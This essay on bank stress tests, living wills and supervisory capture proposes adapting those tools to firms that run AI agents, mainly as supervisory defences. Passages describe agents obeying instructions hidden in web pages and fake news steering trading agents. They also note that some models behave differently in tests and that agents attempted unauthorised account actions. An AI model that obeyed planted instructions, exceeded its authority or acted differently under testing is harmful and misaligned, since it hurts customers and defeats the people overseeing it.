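If the bank's weighted assets stay at 1,000, its capital ratio falls to 6 per cent, just enough to pass with a minimum of 6 per cent. If its losses were 80 instead of 70, it would end with 50 in capital, 10 less than the 60 it needs.

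The bank could close that gap by raising 10 from investors. It could also shrink its weighted assets to about 833, since 50 is 6 per cent of 833, but that would mean lending roughly a sixth less during a recession. Supervisors wanted banks to keep lending, so they told each bank how many dollars to raise instead of giving it a ratio to reach.

The supervisors published the results on 7 May. The 19 companies would lose about $600 billion in the scenario, and ten of them needed another $75 billion of capital in total. Bank of America alone needed $33.9 billion. The ten had six months to raise the money, and the Treasury promised to invest in any that could not. Nine raised it without new public money, and GMAC, a car-finance company, got the rest of what it needed from the Treasury.

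Before the crisis, supervisors had feared that bad news about a bank would start a run. The Treasury's promise made this much less likely, because a depositor who read that a bank was $10 billion short also knew where the money would come from. It is hard to say how much the test itself calmed investors, because the Federal Reserve was also lending heavily and the FDIC was guaranteeing banks' debts. The scenario was not especially harsh. Unemployment averaged 9.3 per cent in 2009, which was worse than supervisors had assumed, although house prices fell far less than they had assumed.

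### The European tests

European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. In November Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of its banks, and the programme set aside up to €35 billion for them.

The officials had assumed that government bonds would fall in price, but they counted losses only on the bonds that banks held for trading, not on the larger share that banks held for the long term. A fuller test would have required European governments to publish an estimate of what would happen if one of them defaulted.

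A new agency, the European Banking Authority, ran a second test in 2011. Eight of 90 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Belgian and French bank, passed easily, with a capital ratio of 10.4 per cent in the severe scenario, but needed a rescue less than three months later. It relied on short-term borrowing, and lenders who worried about its government bonds stopped renewing their loans. The test measured capital, so even an accurate result would not have shown when Dexia would run out of cash.

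Europe also had no common fund for banks that failed the test. A government that exposed a large shortfall at its banks might have had to cover it when some governments could barely borrow, so national officials had a reason to prefer a mild test. The 2011 test did have one lasting benefit. It disclosed each bank's holdings of government bonds by country, and analysts could use those figures to run harsher tests of their own.

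### When banks know the test

The Federal Reserve made stress tests annual after 2009, and since 2020 the results have directly affected capital requirements. The invented bank's ratio fell by four percentage points, so it would need about four points of capital on top of the basic minimum. A bank that can guess how the Federal Reserve will estimate its losses can therefore save a lot of money.

Stress test results became easier to predict. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that banks' projected losses in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated, so a bank that did badly in one year did about as badly in the next. A bank with many risky credit card loans in 2013 probably still had them in 2014, so the correlation doesn't necessarily mean that anyone cheated. Even so, a test provides little new information if everyone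 can predict its results.

Banks also appear to prepare for the date on which they are measured. Cornett and colleagues (2020), in *An Examination of Bank Behavior Around Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the test's starting quarter, and that the improvement later reversed.

The worst example involves Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that owned or guaranteed much of the American mortgage market. Their supervisor published its stress test in full and applied it from 2002. Both companies kept passing until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) explain that the supervisor never updated the test's statistical estimates, although mortgages had become much riskier, and that the test's scenario for house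 prices was too mild. A test with its details fixed in a published rule is slow to change, though publication did not cause either fault.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Leitner and Williams point out in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023) that a bank may refuse to make a sound loan if it does not know how supervisors will treat it. Banks complained that they could not challenge estimates they could not see, and in December 2024 their trade groups sued the Federal Reserve. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its methods in detail and to invite comments on each year's scenarios. Michael Barr, one of its governors, opposed the plan and warned that banks would find a published test easier to game. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve adopted that year's scenarios after public comment, but it kept the capital requirements based on the test unchanged until 2027 so that it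 could first consider comments on its methods.

### A faulty update at an electricity supplier

Peter Conti-Brown, a historian of bank supervision, argues in *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) that stress tests could help manage the risks of increasingly powerful AI companies. For a test of deployers, the most useful measure in place of loan losses is probably the time a firm has to notice a fault and stop its agents before they do an unacceptable amount of harm.

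Suppose an electricity supplier's agents carry out 20,000 tasks an hour, such as opening accounts, changing tariffs and collecting payments. The supervisor sets a limit of 50 harmful actions, for example charging the wrong customer. Then the developer updates the AI model, and the rate of harmful faults jumps to one task in 1,000. The agents now commit 20 harmful actions an hour, so the supplier has

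50 ÷ (20,000 × 1/1,000) = 2.5 hours

The supplier might not know about an update like this. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, notes that vendors update the AI models they host, so a firm may not be running the version it approved.

Complaints would reveal the problem slowly, because many customers will not look at their bill for weeks. Suppose instead the supplier screens every task with software as good as the retailer's in the earlier example, which catches 90 per cent of faulty tasks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of good ones. It flags about 20 tasks an hour on a normal day and about 38 after the update. Somebody who watches the hourly count should notice the rise within an hour, after the agents have done 20 harmful things. If it takes another hour to reach a manager and switch off the agents, the total is 40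 and the supplier passes.

At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, the same response might take two and a half hours. The total would then be 70, and the supplier would fail.

It could do better by giving each new version only 5 per cent of the tasks at first. The faulty version would then commit one harmful action an hour. That would be harder to spot, and might take a whole day to notice, because flags among those tasks would rise only from about one an hour to about two. But the faulty version would do very little further damage even if the response after that was slow.

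| How the supplier installs the update | Harm before anyone notices | Harm during the response | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All tasks at once, weekday | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All tasks at once, Sunday night | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 5 per cent of tasks, Sunday night | 24 | 2.5 | 26.5 |

The staff should not wait until they know what went wrong. Ren and colleagues report that in one set of failed multi-agent runs, the best diagnostic method identified the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the decisive step only 14.2 per cent. A supplier whose rules required a diagnosis before a shutdown would probably exceed the limit.

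Unlike bank supervisors, who cannot cause a recession to test a bank, supervisors of AI agents could run a live test. They could install a deliberately faulty agent in a sealed copy of the supplier's systems, without telling anyone on duty, and time the response. Banks seem to have raised their capital temporarily for stress tests. An unannounced drill would stop a supplier from preparing in a similar way by putting extra people on call for the week of the test.

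### An outage and a wave of malicious instructions

A provider outage causes the opposite problem, because the agents do nothing. Suppose the supplier's AI provider fails for eight hours while 20,000 tasks arrive each hour. The supplier's 300 remaining employees can each handle ten tasks an hour, or 3,000 in total, so 17,000 tasks an hour go undone and the backlog reaches 136,000. When the service returns, the agents can handle up to 25,000 tasks an hour and the employees another 3,000. New tasks would still arrive at the same rate, so the backlog would take 17 more hours to clear.

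That may be tolerable for a customer changing tariff, but not for one whose prepayment meter has cut off the heating. If 2,000 of the tasks each hour are urgent, the employees have enough time to handle them. But a drill could reveal in an afternoon that the employees cannot identify the urgent tasks because the agents normally sort them from the rest.

British banks rehearsed a similar failure in October 2026, when an industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud computing provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In 2027, the Bank of England's next test of how banks recover from disruption will include a scenario involving the most advanced AI, with an emphasis on cyberattacks and on how quickly firms restore their services. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank, Breeden (2026) says authorities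 should expect disruption at many firms at once to be more likely than before. She notes that a repair can itself cause disruption, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024.

In the third scenario, an attacker hides instructions in web pages, and an agent that reads one of the pages may obey them. If 200 of the supplier's tasks each hour involved an altered page and the agents obeyed a quarter of the time, they would take 50 harmful actions in the first hour and use up the whole limit.

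The share that obey would depend heavily on the agent and on the attacker. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which software wrote fake financial news and refined it by watching how trading agents reacted. Of the fake items, 69 per cent influenced the agents' deliberations and 26.7 per cent changed a trade. In another experiment, altering the headlines on a single day reduced agents' annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points and by up to 17.70. The figures are only a rough guide to what would happen at an electricity supplier, because these agents were trading and the attackers sent false information rather than commands. But they do show why a fixed set of malicious pages would soon be a poor test. Attackers, unlike faulty updates, adapt to a firm's defences, so examiners would need to adapt too.

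For the drill, examiners could plant harmless instructions on pages they control, such as a request to send a marked dummy file to an address they own. They would count the files that arrived and measure how long the supplier took to notice.

### Many agents selling at once

A supervisor cannot test for a mass sell-off by examining one firm alone. Suppose 50 funds use agents to manage their investments, and after bad news each agent decides to sell $20 million of a bond that normally trades $500 million a day. Each fund can reasonably tell its supervisor that its sale is only 4 per cent of a day's trading, but the 50 sales add up to two days' trading. The price falls, and the agents may treat the fall as a further reason to sell.

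The Bank of England runs what it calls a system-wide exploratory scenario, in which firms say what they would do in a crisis, learn how the others responded, and respond again. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that officials are discussing turmoil caused by AI as one option for the next exercise but have not decided.

The Bank is also simulating AI agents. When a parliamentary committee accused it of waiting to see what AI would do, Breeden replied that the Bank was testing for herding that could amplify sell-offs, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The main experiment is Project Logos, which the Bank runs with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks. The project has AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market to see which design features make them herd.

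Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, suggests what those features might be. He argues that the danger depends less on how intelligent the agents are than on how much they differ from one another, how directly their decisions turn into trades, how many share the same infrastructure, and how much supervisors can see. His framework is theoretical, and his data do not test it. Researchers could use Project Logos to test it by staging the same crash twice, once with every agent running on one AI model and once with a mixture, and comparing how far prices fell.

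Such results would need careful handling, because real funds give their agents private instructions and data, and Breeden warns that some AI models behave differently in tests. Herding by agents is also mostly a future risk. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in a survey by the Bank and another British regulator, 80 per cent of respondents used agents to support human decisions, but only 22 per cent had agents with "conditional autonomy" and 2 per cent with broad autonomy. Breeden also says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

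She raises the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. This would give people time to think. But agents that expected a halt might rush to sell before it, and a simulation could test for this without putting a real market at risk.

### Could AI agents cause a bank run?

Barr warned in November 2026 that agents might notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at a bank and move their users' deposits automatically, which would leave the bank and its supervisors less time to respond. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without authority the banks could verify.

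Others think a run by agents is unlikely for now. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, points to technical hurdles and to the fact that most depositors rarely move their money. American banks are adding to the hurdles by limiting agents' access to accounts (International Business Times, *Banks are closing the door to AI agents*, 2026).

The sceptics are probably right about the near future, but customer inertia is a weaker reason for doubt than the hurdles. Customers have to overcome their inertia only once, when they set up an agent and connect it to an account. After that, the agent can check interest rates every hour. The hurdles may also disappear if customers start choosing banks that give their agents access.

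This dispute mixes up two worries. One is panic, most of which deposit insurance should still prevent. The other is a search for higher interest, which insurance doesn't stop and may even encourage. *“AI代理时代”的银行危机*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo calls it a bank run when agents move household cash from accounts paying 0.1 per cent to accounts paying 3 to 5 per cent. That would be a run only if the agents moved the cash together. If the withdrawals were spread over two years, they would hurt banks' profits and make loans more expensive, but banks would have time to raise their rates.

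A withdrawal that only costs a bank money when it is slow can make the bank fail when it is fast. Suppose a bank has $20 billion of deposits and $2 billion of cash, and can borrow another $1 billion an hour against its bonds. Agents decide to withdraw $3 billion. If they take two days, the bank can easily pay. If they take half an hour, the bank can raise only $500 million on top of its cash, and it fails to pay the remaining $500 million on time.

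A company that offers personal agents could reduce this risk by adding a random delay of up to six hours to transfers made only to get a better rate. Withdrawals would then average $500 million an hour, which the bank could cover by borrowing. At 4 per cent interest, the delay would cost a customer with $10,000 at most about 27 cents. The measure would not help in a panic, because customers with uninsured deposits at a bank in real trouble would not accept a delay that could cost them a lot of money.

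In a stress test, supervisors could ask the company how much money its agents would move out of a single bank within an hour of a rival bank raising its interest rate, a question only the company has the records to answer.

### What agents have in place of capital

The limit of 50 harmful actions is a little like capital, since a crisis gradually uses it up. But a bank's owners bear the losses that use up its capital, whereas the electricity supplier's customers bear the harm when it wrongly charges them, at least until it repays them. The limit is an amount of harm to outsiders that the supervisor has decided to tolerate.

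Money can make up for some of that harm. The supplier could keep a reserve or buy insurance, and repay every wrong charge with something extra. But some harms are permanent, so a single limit for all harmful actions would be a mistake. A supervisor might allow 50 wrong charges but only one wrongful disconnection, which in practice would require an employee to approve each disconnection.

The closest equivalent to a capital cushion is probably the means to recover, such as an old version ready to take over, employees who still know how to do the work, and people on call who can switch the agents off. Breeden asks whether important financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their main ones from nothing. She also asks whether one firm should be able to take over another's basic services, as Ukrainian banks have planned to do since 2022. Like capital,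 these measures cost money and look wasteful in a good year.

A supplier that failed the test could slow its agents down, so it would not need public money. With a response time of three and a half hours on Sunday nights, it could stay within the limit by capping its agents at about 14,300 tasks an hour instead of 20,000. To return to the higher speed, it could pay someone to work on Sunday nights. Supervisors could publish a result like that with little fear of starting a panic.

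### Who would write the scenario

These calculations all depend on the assumed fault rate. With one fault in 10,000 tasks, the supplier would have 25 hours and would pass easily. Bank supervisors can base their scenarios on a century of recessions, but nobody has comparable records of faulty updates to AI models.

Deployers should not choose the fault rate, since they would gain from a low one. Developers know the most about which updates have gone wrong, but a severe scenario would be bad publicity for their products. Governments' AI institutes run their own tests of AI models and have less to gain from a low rate. They could propose a range of rates based on those tests and on incident reports, and the supervisor could choose one near the high end and change it every year.

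A government may still be unwilling to test some scenarios, as European governments were in 2010. If its own tax office and hospitals depend on one AI provider, officials may not want to publish an estimate of what would happen if that provider failed for a week. The supervisor could help by also publishing each deployer's task rates and response times in enough detail for outsiders to estimate the harsher case themselves.

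## Living wills, from 2010

Supervisors use stress tests to make bank failures less likely, but some banks fail anyway. A living will, also called a resolution plan, is a firm's plan for its own orderly closure. In 2010, Congress required the largest American banks to write them, mainly because Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy in September 2008 with almost no preparation.

Fleming and Sarkar report in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* that the firm's managers decided in August against hiring bankruptcy lawyers, then hired some on 10 September, five days before the firm filed for bankruptcy. The managers still hoped for a buyer and feared that planning for bankruptcy would help to cause it. The day before the filing, they were still considering a six-month wind-down.

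Their fear was reasonable for a firm acting alone, because news that it was planning for its own failure could have scared off lenders. A law that makes every large bank write a plan removes most of this problem, since having a plan no longer suggests that a bank is in trouble.

Lehman had 209 subsidiaries in 21 countries and more than 900,000 derivatives contracts. Bankruptcy law makes most creditors wait while a court works out who should get what, but the other party to a derivatives contract can end it at once. By one estimate, the sudden filing destroyed as much as $75 billion of value, much of it in these contracts. Fleming and Sarkar mention a contrary view that the losses on derivatives were small because Lehman's trading partners had overstated some of their claims.

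People still disagree about how much of the wider panic came from Lehman's bankruptcy itself, but few defend the way Lehman prepared for it. The Cleveland Fed's *How Well Does Bankruptcy Work When Large Financial Firms Fail* notes that critics and defenders of American bankruptcy law both cite Lehman as evidence.

### What a plan must hold

The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* sets out what the agencies look for. A bank must identify its critical services (those, such as payment processing, whose sudden loss would hurt other firms or the economy). It must also list its important legal entities and show how they depend on one another.

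Suppose a group has a payments company, a stockbroker and a small software company that runs the computers for both. Closing the software company would stop payments the same day, even though it looks like an obvious thing to close first because it has no outside customers.

The plan must also cover funding. Suppose the group needs $30 billion in cash to keep its critical services going during the closure. It has $50 billion and is losing $4 billion a day. It then has

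(50 − 30) ÷ 4 = 5 days

in which to file for bankruptcy. If the directors wait eight days in the hope of a rescue, only $18 billion will remain, and the plan will no longer work. The agencies therefore expect each bank to set triggers in advance, which tell the board when to start preparing and when to file.

Finally, the bank needs to plan an order of closure, deciding which businesses it would sell, which it would wind down and which have to keep running in the meantime. The plan should include more than one option, because buyers may be scarce in a crisis.

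### From rejection to approval

Banks submitted the first plans in July 2012. Congress had allowed the Federal Reserve and the FDIC to penalise a bank only if both found its plan "not credible" or unlikely to lead to an orderly bankruptcy. In August 2014 the FDIC rejected the plans of 11 large banks, but the Federal Reserve did not, so the banks could not be penalised. Both agencies criticised many of the plans for relying on unrealistic assumptions about how customers, investors and regulators would behave.

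In April 2016 both agencies rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks. Bank of America could not adequately estimate how much cash its subsidiaries would need. Bank of New York Mellon had made too little progress in identifying the services that its companies shared. JPMorgan Chase planned to shrink its trading business but had no alternative if that failed. If the five banks did not fix their plans by October, the agencies could limit their growth or raise their capital requirements. If the plans were still not fixed two years after such a penalty, the agencies could make the banks sell businesses.

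Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's. Citigroup's was the only plan to satisfy both agencies, and even it had weaknesses to correct. The agencies coordinated their reviews but still disagreed on two of the eight plans, which suggests that the verdicts depended heavily on judgement.

Ten years later the agencies found no significant faults in the plans of the same eight banks or of 56 foreign ones. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026) reports that Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, abstained from the vote to publish the results. He called the process "seriously flawed" because officials had imposed binding requirements without first inviting comments, and he doubted that it added much.

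In September 2026 the agencies reviewed another 15 large banks. They had doubts about whether American Express's plan was feasible but found no formal deficiencies (Sanneh, 2026, *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*). The plans have almost certainly improved since 2012, but it is harder to tell how much of the change in verdicts is due to better plans and how much to more lenient officials.

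The FDIC also collects separate plans from individual insured banks, and in June 2026 it proposed to cut these by more than half. Under the proposal, summarised in Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026), a bank would supply facts that the FDIC would need if the bank failed, such as a map of its computer systems and its daily cutoff time for processing payments. It would no longer have to provide a hypothetical failure scenario or a strategy for dealing with one. The FDIC would also stop judging whether plans are credible.

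Travis Hill, who heads the FDIC, gave part of the reasoning in a 2025 speech, *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, the FDIC ran each through a temporary bank, and depositors kept leaving. Hill would therefore rather sell a failed bank over a weekend, and bidders can make good offers that quickly only if they can see its records.

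Hill has also pointed out that a list of key employees in a filed plan is less useful than the ability to produce an accurate list on the day the bank fails. This is a good argument for testing banks, but the June proposal would drop the tests in the existing rule. The FDIC would instead offer lower insurance fees to banks that show they can quickly give it access to their data or systems. Banks that doubt they would pass could forgo the discount, and those are the banks the FDIC most needs to test.

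### Credit Suisse

The plans for the largest banks had their first serious test in March 2023, when customers of the Swiss bank Credit Suisse were rapidly withdrawing money after years of scandals and poor profits. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports that the Swiss regulator, FINMA, had given the bank's resolution planning full marks only months earlier. Instead of using the plan, the authorities announced on 19 March that rival bank UBS would buy Credit Suisse.

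The plan relied on a bail-in, which makes a bank's bondholders absorb its losses. Suppose a bank has assets of 500, ordinary debts of 440, special bonds of 40 and capital of 20. A loss of 30 leaves it insolvent by 10. Over the weekend, officials cancel the old shares and convert the special bonds into new shares. The bank then has assets of 470 and debts of 440, so its capital is 30. The former bondholders own the bank, and its branches open as usual on Monday.

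FINMA (2023) maintains that it had this option ready, but that the authorities judged the sale faster and less risky. According to Hill, SEC staff had seen possible legal challenges to the bail-in this option involved, because American investors held some of the bonds. A bank can receive the top rating for its planning while such a legal question is unresolved.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, concluded that the plan had given the Swiss an "executable alternative". It thought public money would probably still have been necessary, as BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) reports. This makes sense, because a bail-in repairs a bank's capital but brings in no cash to pay departing depositors.

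Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, said in a speech that the plan would have spread losses over more creditors and so required less public support than the sale did (quoted in Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management*). On this view, the authorities committed more public support to a solution they considered safer.

The best case for planning is that it gave officials a choice. Urban Angehrn, FINMA's chief executive at the time, said in the regulator's annual report on the banks that these options "simply did not exist ten years ago". An alternative to the sale may also have strengthened the government's bargaining position with UBS, the only realistic buyer. But FINMA was defending its own preparations, and nobody had to carry out the plan. The Expert Group on Banking Stability, which advised the Swiss government,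 acknowledged that the sale had quickly steadied the situation but said it raised questions about whether the whole regime was viable. If officials avoid a plan even when a bank has top marks and they have had months to prepare, creditors of the next failing bank may expect a rescue too.

### A plan for switching off agents

A living will for an online travel agency that uses AI agents to rebook customers when airlines cancel flights would cover much the same topics as a bank's. The agency's critical service is helping people who are already travelling, so it should stop selling holidays before it stops rebooking flights. The plan would also show which company holds the contracts with airlines and the AI provider, what each agent depends on, and how the agency would pay for the closure.

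The agency would first stop new runs. An airline's email, a nightly schedule or another agent may start a run even after the agency closes the chat window on its website, so the plan needs to list every way a run can begin.

Employees would then use the logs to sort the runs under way. If an agent has only looked up flights, employees can cancel its run without harm. An agent that has cancelled the old ticket but not bought a new one should normally finish. If an agent has bought the wrong ticket, someone should reverse the purchase while the airline will still refund it.

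The agency should revoke the agents' credentials only after that, because the agents need them to finish or undo their work. These credentials are the passwords, keys and payment cards that let the agents use other systems. Someone should also check who else uses them. If the payroll program shares a key with the agents, revoking it could leave the staff unpaid. But if an attacker controls the agents, the agency must revoke the credentials first, even if that disrupts other systems.

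Unfinished tasks would go to employees or to agents running on another AI model. Each task needs a short note of what the customer wanted and what the first agent had already done. Without that note, an employee might buy a second ticket for a customer who already has one.

The agency would keep the logs in storage that its own engineers cannot alter, and use them to find the people it needs to notify. These would include travellers and outsiders, such as a hotel that received a mistaken cancellation. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip nine days after discovering it. A traveller who flies tomorrow needs to know within hours, so the plan should set a deadline for each kind of harm.

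Banks stop processing payments at a fixed time each day, and officials can use a weekend to arrange the sale of a failing bank before customers return. Agents work nights and weekends, so the agency supervising them has to create its own pause.

A written plan would also go out of date quickly. An examiner could apply Hill's point about key employees by visiting on an ordinary morning and asking for a current list of agents, credentials and runs under way. If the agency needs two days to produce the list, its plan will not help much in an emergency. A bakery with a single agent that orders flour could manage with a one-page plan if someone knows how to switch the agent off and whom to call for flour.

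### When an emergency stop does harm

Suppose the travel agency's agents start 6,000 runs an hour and each run takes four minutes. The number under way at any moment is

6,000 × 4/60 = 400

In each run, the agent cancels the old ticket and then takes 24 seconds to buy the new one. That is a tenth of the run, so about 40 of the 400 customers have no ticket at any moment. If an engineer cuts off all the agents at once, those 40 people are left without seats, and on a busy day the remaining seats may sell before an employee can help them.

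Whether the engineer should stop the runs immediately or let them finish depends on what is wrong. If a faulty update makes one run in 1,000 go wrong, letting all 400 finish will probably cause no further errors, or at most one or two. If an attacker has taken over half the agents, letting them finish could harm 200 customers. When the harms are equally bad, stopping immediately is better only if more than about 10 per cent of the runs under way would go wrong.

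The harms often differ in severity. An employee can find a stranded traveller another flight, but can't recall passport details that an agent has sent to a criminal. If bad runs could leak such details, a much lower share of them would justify an immediate stop. The agency therefore needs one switch that stops new runs but lets existing ones finish, and another that stops everything. It should decide in advance who may use each, since an engineer at 3 a.m. will not have time for these calculations.

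The second switch would be much safer if the agents bought each new ticket before cancelling the old one, where the airline allows it. An immediate stop would then leave about 40 customers with two tickets, which would cost money but strand nobody at the airport.

Stopping some agents can do harm even when they are not in the middle of a task. If a supermarket relies on an agent to watch for freezer alarms and the agent is switched off at night, a freezer could fail unnoticed and the food could spoil by morning. Supervisors who order a pause should ask what the agent is watching and specify which kind of stop they mean.

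### A bankrupt deployer

The travel agency's plan assumes that it still has staff, money and a working AI model. Losing any of these calls for different preparations.

| Event | What is missing | What the firm needs most |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer stops one agent | The agent | People who can take over its tasks |
| The deployer fails | Money, and soon staff | Cash set aside for the closure, and someone with authority to run it |
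| The developer's AI model disappears | The AI model | A substitute the firm has already tested |

If a deployer runs out of money, its agents may keep working after their supervisors have left. They will stop when the AI provider or cloud company cuts off an unpaid account, which amounts to an unplanned emergency stop. Many large banks have changed their contracts with important suppliers so that service continues during a bankruptcy as long as the bank keeps paying. A deployer could do the same, but it would also need enough cash to keep paying. If an orderly closure takes ten days and costs $80,000 a day, the directors should start it before the firm's cash falls below $800,000.

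Character.AI's bankruptcy raised the question of what happens to users and their data. The company, once worth more than $1 billion, offers AI companions with whom people often discuss private matters. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, and it announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

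In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the service will keep running and users' data will move with it, except the accounts and data of people under 18. Section 363 of American bankruptcy law lets a buyer take over assets free of creditors' claims. Barclays used it to buy Lehman's American brokerage within about a week.

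When a bank fails, its customers usually want their accounts to move to the buyer, because they want access to their money. When an AI companion company fails, a user who has confided in the companion may prefer that the company delete the chats. But the company's creditors want the highest price, and a buyer may pay more for the platform if it comes with the users and their chat histories. No one in the sale has much reason to represent the users, so a public official would have to do it.

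Character.AI's companions mainly talk, but a company that offers personal agents would also have access to its users' email and payment cards. A sale could pass that access to a firm the users never chose. The company's living will should make each permission lapse on the day of the sale unless the user renews it, and should give users time to download or delete their records. These terms would probably lower the sale price, so the company should adopt them before it has creditors who would object.

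### A missing AI model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models, which returned on 1 July. The dates are from Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) calls the episode improvised and says informal negotiations ended it. He discusses the developers and the government, but not the firms whose agents ran on the withdrawn models.

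A deployer in that position would still have had its staff, money and permissions. It could have moved its agents to one of Anthropic's less advanced models or to another company's model. But the results from Huyut's simulated bank suggest that the deployer would first have needed to test the substitute with its own tools and instructions.

The models were gone for 19 days, but nobody could have known on the first day how long the withdrawal would last. Suppose testing a substitute takes five days. A firm that had already tested one could switch the same afternoon. A firm that started testing on 12 June would lose five days, and one that waited a week before starting would lose 12. Waiting is tempting because testing costs money and the models might return the next day. A living will could prevent this delay by requiring tests to begin within a day of any withdrawal, however short people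 expect it to be.

The choice of substitute matters too. Thomas notes that the White House also put pressure on OpenAI, so a backup from another American developer might have been restricted as well. An open-weight model, which a firm can download and run on its own computers, is much harder for a developer or government to take away. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading models, but they may be good enough to rebook flights until the original model is available again.

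Returning to the original model would also need care, because by 1 July a firm that had switched would have had agents working on the substitute for days or weeks, with some tasks half finished. Moving them all back at once would repeat the risk of the first switch without the emergency that justified it. The firm could instead let existing runs finish on the substitute and bring the original model back in stages, as in the electricity supplier's update.

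## Research on the capture of supervisors, 2009 to 2019

Examinations, stress tests and living wills depend on officials who are willing to tell a firm what it does not want to hear. After the crisis of 2007 to 2009, many people attributed examiners' patience with banks such as Washington Mutual to capture, a supervisor's drift towards serving the firms it supervises. Over the next ten years, researchers tried to find out whether this explanation was right.

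Older theories of capture were about material self-interest. An examiner might go easy on a bank in the hope of a well-paid job there (the "revolving door"), or an agency might depend on fees from the banks it supervises. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, adds a kind of capture that needs no reward. He argues that officials more readily accept an argument from people who seem part of their own group, have higher status, or know them socially. In one experiment he cites, researchers labeled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, but chose them more or less at random. Other players still offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.

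Kwak admits that this "cultural capture" is usually impossible to prove, because an official always has other reasons for holding a belief. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he writes that nobody has data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

A decision that favours a bank isn't proof of capture either. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a California resident, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the lawsuit, the OCC proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest, which meant that they were subject only to the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC, and Citibank won. The rule helped Citibank, but Kwak concedes that sparing banks 50 different sets of fee rules might also make credit cheaper for everyone. An official could have reached that view alone or picked it up from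 bankers, and the rule would have been the same.

Capture is also a matter of degree. The Tobin Project, the research group behind the book that includes Kwak's chapter, says that completely captured agencies are probably rare.

### Inside the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had done so badly before the crisis. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reports that Beim had unlimited access on condition that the results stayed secret. He interviewed dozens of employees, who described examiners afraid to contradict their bosses and managers who weakened findings until everyone could agree on them. "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," one supervisor told him. Senior officials asked Beim to delete the remark, and he refused.

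Beim's interviewees had little reason to protect the New York Fed in a secret report. But they were explaining a failure after the event, when people are often tempted to blame their bosses, and Beim had no similar interviews with staff at an agency that had done well.

Beim urged the New York Fed to hire specialists who would speak up. In October 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks follow the rules, and placed her at Goldman Sachs. The Fed fired her after seven months. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in 2014.

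Many of the recordings concern a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander. Goldman told its examiners about the deal on a Friday in January 2012 and closed it that Sunday. For a fee of about $40 million, Goldman would hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which reduced the capital Santander needed. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require the New York Fed's consent. A Goldman executive told the examiners that the clause was only for Goldman's benefit, and they moved on.

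After the meeting, one examiner worried that tough questions would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. The team discussed sending Goldman a nonbinding letter of concern, but it isn't clear whether it did.

This could be capture, but the New York Fed's chief lawyer had warned Silva not to claim powers the agency did not have. If the deal was legal, even a fully independent examiner might not have been able to stop it.

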